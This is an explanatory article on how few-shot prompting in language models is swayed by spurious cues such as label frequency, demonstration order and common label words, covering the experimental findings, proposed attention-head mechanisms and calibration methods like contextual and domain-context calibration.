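# How in-context learning responds to spurious cues in prompts and demonstrations

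## How few-shot prompting works and what counts as a spurious cue

In-context learning means that a language model performs a task using examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far. When that text is a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one, the most probable continuation is often the right answer. The model's answer may also depend on spurious cues, which are features of the prompt that its author did not intend to influence the answer, such as which label is most frequent, which label comes last, the layout of the text, or a stray word that happens to accompany one answer. Researchers have measured the effects of these cues since 2021.

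In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 and most of the vocabulary for describing few-shot prompting. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations (worked examples, each an input with its label), a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Their few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" only for the apparent learning of new tasks. The broader sense, which covers both possibilities, is safer because researchers still disagree about how much learning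 takes place.

### The parts of a prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a prompt for sentiment analysis that is about as short as a few-shot prompt can be:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations and the third holds the test input. The format is the template around the reviews, here the words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" and the line breaks. Other templates, such as a question and answer or an imitation of a web page, would also work. The label words "Positive" and "Negative" stand for the two classes. Changing the order of the demonstrations, here by swapping the first two lines, doesn't change the evidence about the task, but it changes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt because the model processes text from left to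 right.

Demonstrations carry information about the form of the answer as well as its content. LAMBADA, one of the tests Brown and colleagues used, requires a model to predict the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a language model gives some probability to longer continuations. Demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format show that the answer is a single word. Few-shot prompting therefore works partly because models are sensitive to format, and only some of that sensitivity is a fault.

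### Reading off a label

There are two ways to turn the model's output into a label. One is to compare probabilities. After the final "Sentiment:", the experimenter looks up the probability of "Positive" and of "Negative" as the next token and takes the larger. For a test input $x$, a context $C$ (everything that precedes it) and a set $L$ of label words, the answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} P(y \mid x, C).$$

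Every other continuation drops out, however probable it is. The method always yields an answer, but the answer depends on the choice of label words. Brown and colleagues gave the options in yes-or-no tasks meaningful names such as "True" and "False" in preference to 0 and 1. Where options ran to several tokens they usually compared the likelihood per token, so that long options would not lose merely for being long. On three datasets they also divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which offsets the advantage of phrases that are likely anywhere. (Later calibration methods develop the same thought.)

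The other way is to let the model write and then parse the text, either by matching strings or by using a second model to sort responses into the permitted answers. The appropriate method depends on the model's training. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains such a model further on tasks phrased as instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei and Bosma, 2021) describes instruction tuning a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets. Researchers commonly count OpenAI's InstructGPT models as instruction-tuned too. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), those models have GPT-3's architecture and differ from GPT-3 only in their further training on human data, which used people's preferences among outputs as the reward signal.

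*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that comparing probabilities made sense for GPT-3 because a model that follows instructions poorly produces free text that is hard to interpret. But an instruction-tuned model may begin its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer, so the probabilities of the label words at the first position can be a poor guide to what it goes on to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answers taken from first-token probabilities with those in the written text for six instruction-tuned models. On survey questions, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with correct answers, the 7-billion model scored 41.0% from its text and 34.9% from its first token.

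In that study, some prompts included a dummy question to show the expected layout. Its options were placeholders such as "Option 1", and its answer happened to be C. When answers were read from first-token probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter model chose C for about 85% of the real questions after seeing the dummy, compared with 32.1% under an instruction without it. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options. The measured effect of a spurious cue therefore depends on both the model and how its answers are read.

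### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is a property of the prompt or the input that affects the answer but is not part of the intended task. The term "shortcut" has a slightly different meaning. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, define shortcuts by their consequences, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. Writers use both terms loosely, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes this looseness across machine learning. It also argues that the strength of a correlation should not settle whether it is spurious. In a prompt, a feature that accompanies one label in every demonstration may be either the task itself or an accident, depending on what the prompt writer intended, and the prompt may not state that intention.

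The cues that researchers have studied fall into three kinds.

Label statistics are properties of the demonstrated answers that don't depend on the inputs: how often each label occurs, which label appears nearest the end, and how common the label word is in ordinary text. They tend to produce label bias, which *Beyond Performance* (2024) describes as a higher probability for certain answers regardless of the test input.

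Presentation covers the prompt's template, punctuation, spacing and arrangement, for example whether a colon follows the word "Passage". The order of the demonstrations falls under both presentation and label statistics, because swapping two demonstrations can also change which label comes last.

Input features are words, topics, writing styles, lengths or punctuation marks in the texts the model has to classify. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) is an early example of work that plants such features on purpose by embedding a pattern in several demonstrations so that the pattern appears with one label.

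Spurious cues can also be classified by their source. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) derive one bias from each of the three terms in the formula above: the label word $y$, the context $C$, and the kind of text that $x$ belongs to. Their example of the third is a model that must classify patients as "sick" or "healthy". Medical text is mostly about ill people, so its ordinary vocabulary may favour "sick" even without any mention of a particular symptom. Song and colleagues instead separate preferences the model acquired in training from those it picked up from the demonstrations. The word "food" in a review could favour a label for either reason. The distinction matters in practice because an experimenter can in principle measure a constant bias towards one label and subtract it, whereas a feature present in only some inputs needs a different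 remedy.

### Why a few demonstrations fit several rules

In the prompt above, "Subpar acting" is labeled Negative and "Beautiful film" is labeled Positive. Sentiment explains these labels, but so do three other rules: reviews containing the word "film" are Positive, reviews of more than twelve letters are Positive, or the labels alternate. The two demonstrations don't rule out any of these three rules, all of which would label the test input "Amazing" Negative.

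Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) give a more realistic example in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Every demonstration labeled 1 is a positive film review, and every demonstration labeled 0 is a negative restaurant review. Let $h_1$ be the rule that labels by sentiment and $h_2$ the rule that labels by topic. For each demonstration, $h_1(x) = h_2(x) = y$, so both rules fit perfectly. The rules give different labels to a positive restaurant review, which is 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic. Si and colleagues used such inputs to find out which rule GPT-3 models had followed. The demonstrations fit either label, so the model can get the intended task right only if its existing biases happen to favor that task, or if something else in the prompt, such as an instruction or an informative label word, indicates it.

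Adding demonstrations quickly makes accidental cues less likely. Suppose each demonstration has or lacks some irrelevant property at random, with equal odds. With two demonstrations of opposite labels, the property lines up with the labels, in one direction or the other, half the time; with sixteen, it does so about once in 33,000 times. But in the film and restaurant prompt, topic lines up with sentiment because of how someone gathered the reviews, and adding a hundred more from the same two piles wouldn't change that. However long the prompt, there will also be contrived rules that fit every demonstration but diverge from the intended rule on other inputs.

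*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) uses an artificial task in which the remaining possibilities can be counted exactly. The hidden task is one of 60 equally likely rules for sorting messages, and for any given message, 15 of them assign it to category A. One demonstration in category A therefore leaves 15 possible rules, and one outside it leaves 45. A specific written note leaves 2. A broad note eliminates most of them, leaving 20, but on its own it doesn't change the best prediction for a new message, because a quarter of those 20 rules still assign the message to A.

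So it matters which demonstrations a prompt contains, as well as how many. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) contrasts ambiguous demonstrations, which fit several plausible rules, with identifying ones, which point more strongly to one rule. Identifying demonstrations gave higher accuracy on both of its tasks when the template, distribution of test inputs and number of demonstrations (two, four or eight) were the same, and the gap generally widened as demonstrations were added. Ambiguity also occurs naturally in language. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses translations from English into Japanese that would be equally correct as translations into Chinese.

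### Four ways to label the demonstrations

A model that answers the sentiment prompt correctly may have drawn on two different things. Its semantic prior is what it already associates with an input and a label word before any demonstration enters the prompt: "amazing" goes with "Positive" in ordinary English. The input-label mapping is the rule from inputs to labels that the demonstrations show. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the corresponding abilities. Task recognition uses the demonstrations only to identify a task that the model already knows, and leaves the rest to the semantic prior. Task learning picks up a new mapping from the pairs. Formally, a model confined to task recognition satisfies

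$$P(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = P(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}),$$

which means that it makes use of the inputs and of the labels but not of which label went with which input.

The two abilities lead to the same answers when the labels are correct, so experimenters change the labels to distinguish them. Pan and colleagues compared correct labels with random ones and with abstract symbols. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues compared correct labels with flipped ones, which are systematically swapped to contradict the semantic prior, and with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". The table gives the predictions for a task with two equally frequent classes.

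| Labels in the demonstrations | Task recognition only | Task learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Well above 50% | Well above 50% |
| Random | About the same as with correct labels | About 50%, as there is no mapping to learn |
| Flipped | Still above 50% | Below 50%, and 0% at the extreme |
| "Foo" and "bar" | About 50%, as the label words carry no meaning | Well above 50% |

In the flipped condition, the test inputs keep their true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations gets a low score. A model that scores 80% with correct labels and reverses every answer when the labels flip will score 20%. Flipping only half of the labels in a two-class task is equivalent to making them random. In the "foo" and "bar" condition, an answer counts as correct if it matches the mapping in the prompt. Even arbitrary symbols may carry associations. Pan and colleagues found that "0" tends to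 be associated with negative, so they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt.

Real models presumably mix the two abilities, which makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. With flipped labels, a model could score 50% by following the demonstrations half the time or by answering "Positive" to every input, which would score 50% in all four conditions. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) partly addresses this problem by separately measuring agreement with the truth, with the model's prior and with the prompt.

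It's also unclear how distinct task recognition and task learning are. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) attributes them to largely different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In this account, some heads steer the model's internal state towards the label words as a group, and others steer it towards the correct label within that group. Pan and colleagues cautioned that a large model might match an apparently new mapping to some concept from its pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

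The distinction between task recognition and task learning shows why spurious cues and model size should be discussed together. A model capable only of task recognition could not pick up a planted feature from the demonstrations, because the feature is linked to a label only in the input-label pairs. Label frequencies could still sway it, since it does use the labels. A model capable of task learning can use the pairs, and in the film and restaurant prompt the pairs support topic just as well as sentiment. Better task learning would therefore seem to help a model learn wrong mappings as well as right ones.

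Brown and colleagues raised a version of this worry in 2020, arguing that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of its training data. They were discussing fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights on examples of a single task, and they considered the lower risk of learning too narrow a distribution an advantage of few-shot prompting. But sixteen demonstrations are also a very narrow sample, and the models that process them have become larger and better trained. The central question is whether such models infer the intended task more reliably or rely more heavily on any cue that fits the demonstrations. Flipped labels alone cannot answer it, because a model that follows them may be good at inference or merely suggestible. Test inputs for which the cue and the intended rule predict different labels are more informative, provided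 the prompt gives the model some way to tell which rule is intended.

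## From 2021: label frequency, example order and common words shift the answer

In 2021 two groups measured how much a model's accuracy could change when the task stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues, whose sentiment prompt appears above, tested GPT-3 at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) and the older GPT-2 at 1.5 billion. They used six text classification datasets, a fact-retrieval test called LAMA, and tasks that involve extracting a detail from a sentence, such as an airline's name.

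Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of example order on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with about as many Positive as Negative ones. They drew ten sets of four demonstrations and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each set in all 24 orders. Reordering the same four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. With only two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% when a Negative review came before a Positive one and 51.3% when the two were reversed.

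More demonstrations didn't reliably help. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 demonstrations, and on DBPedia, which has 14 topic classes, adding the first demonstration lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Model size affected the variation differently depending on the task. Across five random sets of four demonstrations, the standard deviation of accuracy on SST-2 fell from 10.2 percentage points with the 2.7-billion model to 3.3 with the 175-billion model. On CB, which tests whether one statement follows from another, it rose from 11.9 points with the smaller model to 19.4 with the larger one.

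### Majority label, recency and common token bias

Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three kinds of label bias. One is majority label bias, the tendency to give answers that are frequent in the prompt. When most of the four SST-2 demonstrations were Positive, the 2.7-billion-parameter model mostly answered Positive, although the test reviews were evenly split. A prompt with one demonstration is the extreme case because it contains only one label. The model often repeated that label, which explains why one demonstration can do worse than none.

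A similar bias appears on LAMA, which has no fixed classes and where the model completes statements such as "Obama was born in". After four demonstrations, 50.2% of the small model's answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, while only 24.7% of the correct answers matched one. Strictly, this is evidence that the model copies from the prompt in general, because the answers it repeats need not be in the majority.

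Recency bias is the tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When two Positive demonstrations were followed by two Negative ones, the small model answered mostly Negative. In one unbalanced prompt, the last label outweighed the majority label, and nearly 90% of the answers were Negative although three quarters of the demonstrations were Positive. The paper prints this prompt's labels as "P P N", but the experiment used four demonstrations, so a share of three quarters implies P P P N.

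On LAMA, Zhao and colleagues compared how often the model repeated the answer from each position in the prompt with how often that answer was correct.

| Position of the demonstration | Model repeats its answer | Its answer is correct | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

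The model repeated the third answer most often, but that answer was also correct most often, so a better measure is how much more often the model repeated an answer than that answer was correct. This excess is nearly twice as large in the second half of the prompt as in the first. The repeat rates add up to far more than 50.2%, so the two calculations evidently counted repeats differently, and only the comparison between positions is reliable.

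Common token bias comes from pretraining and can occur without demonstrations. A model gives more probability to words that appeared often in its training data, including label words. On DBPedia, whose classes are equally large, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a label word's frequency on the web and the rate at which GPT-3 predicted its class was 0.67, which is moderate and based on only 14 words. Frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation, and the rest may come from how well each word fits its class.

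### Why the biases act like a shifted threshold

None of these pulls depends on what the test input says. For a given prompt, each adds roughly the same amount to one label's score whatever the review. In a two-class task this can be written in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Positive} \mid x, C)}{P(\text{Negative} \mid x, C)} \approx s(x) + b_{\text{majority}} + b_{\text{recency}} + b_{\text{token}}.$$

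Here $s(x)$ is the evidence from the review, and the three $b$ terms are biases that stay constant for the prompt $C$. They add up to a single shift and can cancel each other. The model answers Positive when $s(x)$ plus this shift exceeds zero, meaning a probability above 50%. A positive shift pushes some Negative reviews above this threshold, and raising the threshold by the same amount corrects the error.

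Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an SST-2 prompt that made GPT-3 give most reviews a high probability of Positive. The usual 50% threshold produced many false positives, while a 68% threshold, the best for that prompt, gave 94% accuracy. A probability of 68% is odds of 0.68 to 0.32, so the prompt had in effect multiplied the odds of Positive by about 2.1. By this estimate, a review that scored 60% Positive was slightly more likely to be Negative than Positive.

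So a model can score near chance and still separate good reviews from bad ones nearly perfectly. Low accuracy from a bad prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't do the task. But finding the 68% required labeled validation data, which most users of few-shot prompts have little of. Calibration methods, the subject of the next section, try to estimate the shift without labeled data.

Moving a threshold cannot change how the model ranks the inputs, so if a bad example order also makes the model rank less favorable reviews above more favorable ones, no threshold will correct the ranking.

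### Whether a good order works for another model

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied order across a wider range of model sizes, using four versions of GPT-2 from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 2.7 and 175 billion. They varied the order of the same demonstrations, mostly four at a time, on eleven classification datasets. For the largest model they could afford only 12 orders of two sets. Size again helped on some tasks more than others. The standard deviation for the 175-billion-parameter model was 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

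Orders that worked well for one model did not reliably work for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by accuracy for each model, the rank correlation between the two GPT-3 sizes was only 0.05. They also ranked the six ways of arranging two Positive and two Negative labels, ignoring which reviews were used, and those rankings didn't agree between models either. This is hard to explain by recency alone, because if every model favoured the last label to a similar degree, the same arrangements should do well or badly in all of them. A ranking of six items is noisy, but the ranking of all 24 orders also showed almost no agreement between the two GPT-3 sizes.

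Most bad orders led the model to give one label far too often, which fits the threshold account. However, when Lu and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' calibration method to GPT-2, accuracy still varied widely between orders, although the average rose. Either the method's estimate of the shift's size was wrong for some orders, or order affects more than the threshold.

Their own remedy was to choose a better order without any extra labeled data. They prompted the model with each candidate order and let it continue writing, which produced new, invented inputs in the style of the demonstrations. They pooled these inputs, threw away the labels that the model had attached to them, and used every candidate order to classify the pool. Their more successful score for an order $c$, called GlobalE, is the entropy of the resulting labels:

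$$\text{GlobalE}(c) = -\sum_{v} p_c(v) \log p_c(v),$$

where $p_c(v)$ is the share of the pool that received label $v$. An order that labels everything Positive scores 0, and one that splits the pool evenly between two labels scores the maximum, about 0.69. A second score, LocalE, averages the entropy of the model's probabilities input by input, and so penalizes orders that make the model confident about everything.

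Keeping the four orders ranked best by GlobalE raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across the datasets, compared with 9.6% for LocalE. For the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.8%, while the four orders that did best on the real validation data reached 88.9%. The 175-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.9%, with less than a point to gain. GlobalE favors orders that spread predictions evenly across classes, even when the true classes are unbalanced, which could lower accuracy on unbalanced tasks. Accuracy still rose for five of the six models on SST-5, a sentiment dataset with five unbalanced classes.

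### How a transformer comes to copy earlier labels

These experiments show that models copy labels but do not explain how. Attention heads are part of the explanation. At the last position of the prompt, a head compares a query vector with the key vector at each earlier position, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and adds information from those positions in proportion to their weights.

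Some attention heads specialize in continuing repeated patterns. When a token appears again, such a head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this copying behaviour and argues that they also play a major role in less literal kinds of in-context learning. Few-shot prompts are full of repeated patterns. In sentiment classification, for example, a label follows "Sentiment:" in every demonstration, so purely literal induction at the final "Sentiment:" would copy an earlier label regardless of the review.

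Experiments that disable attention heads suggest that induction is important, at least in small models and on artificial material. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used invented token sequences. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Disabling random heads had little effect. Other mechanisms also use the demonstrated answers. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified influential heads that attend to those answers in few-shot prompts but, unlike induction heads, don't continue repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also treats the two types of head as distinct, though correlated.

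*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and GPT-J perform classification in two stages. In the early layers, each label word gathers information from the demonstration before it, and in the deep layers, the final position reads that information from the label words. Cutting label words off from the preceding text in the first five layers changed the models' answers a great deal. The same cut in the last five layers, or for other words, made little difference. In the deep layers, the attention each label word received predicted the model's answer fairly well, with a score close to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

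Majority label bias follows almost directly from this arrangement. If $\alpha_i$ is the attention on the $i$-th label word, the support for label $y$ is roughly

$$\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \alpha_i.$$

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) proposed that majority label bias arises because more frequent labels receive more attention. With three Positive demonstrations and one Negative one, all equally similar to the test input, Positive receives three quarters of the attention on labels. They had found a dozen attention heads in each of Llama-7B and GPT-J that promote either "foo" or "bar" as a label. Disabling the six heads that promote the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. They attributed recency bias to position embeddings, which tell the model where each token is. Their corrections to these heads reduced majority label bias by 22%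 and recency bias by 17%.

Common token bias seems to have a different origin. In Llama-2 7B, *UniBias* (2024) traces it to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and can favour a label word regardless of context. It also found some attention heads that consistently favour the last demonstration.

A more recent circuit analysis suggests that some models partly correct for recency. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied pretrained models of three to four billion parameters from the Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 families, again with arbitrary labels. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads attend to demonstrations of the same class as the test input and copy their labels. These heads give later demonstrations more weight, with the last receiving about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the first. A smaller group of "brake" heads lowers the probability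 of the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled these brake heads, the model favoured whichever label came last.

That correction works only on average. Reordering the demonstrations left the mean margin between the right and wrong label unchanged, but on half of the prompts it changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. The readers' recency effect would also be too weak to reproduce the P P P N result from GPT-3, because the first three demonstrations together still outweigh a last one with 2.3 times the weight of the first. GPT-3 2.7B must have had a stronger recency effect or a different kind.

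### Label frequency in newer models

*Delta-KNN* (2025), a study of detecting Alzheimer's disease from language, still found that most ways of choosing a single demonstration gave much lower accuracy than using none. It identifies skewed labels as a likely cause of the drop.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tests this more directly. Llama-3.1-8B acted as a judge, deciding whether another model's answers to questions about videos were acceptable. The judge saw four example verdicts and assessed the same answers in every condition. With three Yes examples and one No, it accepted 86.0% of the answers on one dataset and 83.0% on the other, while human annotators accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. With one Yes and three No, its acceptance rates were within two percentage points of the human rates.

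Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a bias towards Yes that a surplus of No examples must first cancel. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted about as many answers as the humans did, so its verdicts show no such bias. A shifted threshold could produce the same asymmetry if many answers were just short of a Yes and few were just beyond it. The evidence is also limited, because each skew was tested with only one set of examples, and the Yes-heavy set had a different mix of question types. A check with single examples pointed in the same direction, with acceptance 5 to 7 points higher after a Yes than after a No.

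### Long prompts and the position of the demonstrations

Lu and colleagues concluded from experiments on GPT-2 that order sensitivity persists no matter how many demonstrations a prompt contains, but GPT-2's context window holds only 1,024 tokens. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with up to 2,000 demonstrations, using variants of Llama 2 and other models of about 7 billion parameters. On all five of their classification datasets, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10.

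Random shuffling is a mild test for a long prompt, because the labels stay well mixed. Bertsch and colleagues also sorted the demonstrations by label. On a dataset of customer requests with 151 labels, sorting had little effect in short prompts but lowered a Llama 2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations. They suggest that the model needs demonstrations with different labels near one another to interpret each one properly. Recency could also contribute, since a sorted prompt ends in a run of identical labels. If so, the wrong answers should be concentrated among the last few labels in the prompt.

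The stability of long prompts may not extend beyond classification. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same demonstrations and confirmed that accuracy varied little on classification tasks. On reasoning tasks whose demonstrations include worked solutions, accuracy varied more, and the variation grew as demonstrations were added.

Moving the whole block of demonstrations matters too. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) tried four positions with ten open models and eight tasks. Earlier positions usually gave higher accuracy and steadier answers, especially in smaller models, while demonstrations at the very end changed many answers without making them more accurate. No position was best everywhere. (Changes to the template itself are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

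### Where the evidence on order stops

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent comparison in *Order Matters*. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tested each set in ten orders, with 8 to 28 demonstrations per prompt. They covered open models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and one closed model, GPT-5-nano. The average standard deviation was 1.97 points when the order changed and 2.25 when the demonstrations changed. Order therefore still mattered nearly as much as the choice of demonstrations, but both effects were much smaller than the swings reported in 2021.

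It's less clear that newer training made these order effects small. On AG News and DBPedia, the order effect averaged about 2.7 points across the models Li and colleagues tested, while Lu and colleagues had reported spreads of 1.7 and 0.9 points for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers of demonstrations and calculated their spreads differently, but it gives no sign that small models of 2025 are less sensitive to order than the largest model of 2020.

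The order effect doesn't change consistently with model size either. In the Qwen2.5 family it fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion, but in the Llama 3 family it was higher at 8 billion (2.8) than at 1 billion (1.8). In Li and colleagues' own figures, GPT-5-nano's order effect was 2.3 points, lower than those of Llama 3 8B and both small DeepSeek models in the comparison, though they describe it as apparently the most order-sensitive model of all. Order affected GPT-5-nano more than the choice of demonstrations did, by a wider margin than in any other model.

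Li and colleagues left out the full-size GPT-5 and the Claude models because of the cost, and their open models are all much smaller than the largest GPT-3. Bertsch and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on long prompts, but they measured only accuracy, ran each length once and did not reshuffle the examples. For closed models, the most recent direct evidence on order therefore comes from GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025.

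## From 2021: calibration methods and the limits of what they correct

Calibration methods estimate the threshold shift without labeled data. They measure the model's bias toward particular labels on inputs that give little or no reason to choose one, then remove that bias from its answers to real inputs. (Calibration in statistics usually has a different aim, which is to match a model's confidence to its accuracy.) The methods differ mainly in what they use as the neutral input, and several of their failures come from inputs that turned out not to be neutral.

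### Asking the model about "N/A"

Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration. The experimenter leaves the template and the demonstrations unchanged, puts the string "N/A" where the test input would go, and records the probability of each label word. For every real input, the experimenter then divides each label's probability by the recorded one and picks the label with the largest result:

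$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}.$$

With "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film" as demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, which leaves 38.2% for Negative. Suppose a real review scores 58% Positive and 42% Negative. Dividing each score by the "N/A" probability for the same label gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for Positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. With two labels, this procedure just moves the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%, so only reviews that score between those values change label. In log-odds, the estimated shift is $\log(0.618/0.382)$, or about 0.48.

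The estimate holds only for one prompt, because changing the order of the examples or the template changes the model's response to "N/A". Repeating the query for a new prompt takes little compute. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string.

The table shows some of their largest gains from calibration on GPT-3 and some cases where it lowered accuracy. In TREC, the model sorts questions into six types. In RTE, it decides whether one statement follows from another, and in ATIS, as used here, it extracts a departure date from a flight request.

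| Task | Parameters | Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 175 billion | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| SST-2 | 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| AG News | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| TREC | 175 billion | 8 | 45.6% | 66.9% |
| LAMA | 175 billion | 4 | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| SST-2 | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| RTE | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
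| ATIS | 13 billion | 1 | 97.9% | 95.5% |

The losses are small, and most occur where the model was already doing well. (The DBPedia gain of 37.7 points exceeds the 30-point maximum given in Zhao and colleagues' abstract.) On RTE, however, the largest GPT-3 had room to improve, scoring between 58% and 66% on a two-class task, yet calibration changed its accuracy by at most two points. Either the model couldn't rank the RTE pairs correctly, or "N/A" gave a poor estimate of the shift.

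Calibration also usually made accuracy depend less on which demonstrations the prompt contained. The 175-billion-parameter model's standard deviation on CB with four demonstrations fell from 19.4 points to 6.7. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's standard deviation on TREC rose slightly, from 11.5 to 13.2.

The choice of neutral input strongly affects how much calibration helps. On SST-2 with one demonstration, uncalibrated accuracy was 66.5%. Calibrating with the word "the" raised it to 69.1%, and calibrating with "the man." raised it to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues chose their three inputs because that combination did best on AG News. They also report that their correction on AG News came close to the best one they could find using labeled validation data, but this comparison favors their method because they chose the inputs on the same dataset.

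### From placeholders to real inputs

Fei and colleagues found that "N/A" is biased. On sentiment tasks, calibrating GPT-J with it left the model biased towards the positive class, and a single random English word worked better on average. A placeholder also contains none of the task's vocabulary. On a dataset of tweets labeled "hate" or "neutral", GPT-J was not biased towards either label when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when given random words from the tweets.

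Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore uses scrambled words from the task as the neutral input. The experimenter pools the words of the unlabeled test inputs, draws 20 random texts $r_1, \dots, r_{20}$ of average length, and averages the model's label probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{j=1}^{20} P(y \mid r_j, C).$$

As before, the experimenter divides the probabilities for a real input by these averages. Across 24 datasets, Fei and colleagues report average improvements of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 in Macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight and so penalizes a model that ignores one. On three Twitter tasks without demonstrations, GPT-J scored 56.0 uncalibrated, 30.9 after calibration with "N/A" and 65.9 after calibration with random task words. On datasets where the vocabulary strongly favored one label, GPT-3 showed no consistent improvement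 with size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, but calibration with task words raised scores at every size.

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, had already given up artificial inputs. They ran the model on real but unlabeled inputs and looked for groups in its outputs. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of log-probabilities that the model gives to the $N$ labels for one input, they assumed that the lists for each class form a bell-shaped cluster, and fitted the mixture

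$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n \, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x} \mid \mu_n, \Sigma_n).$$

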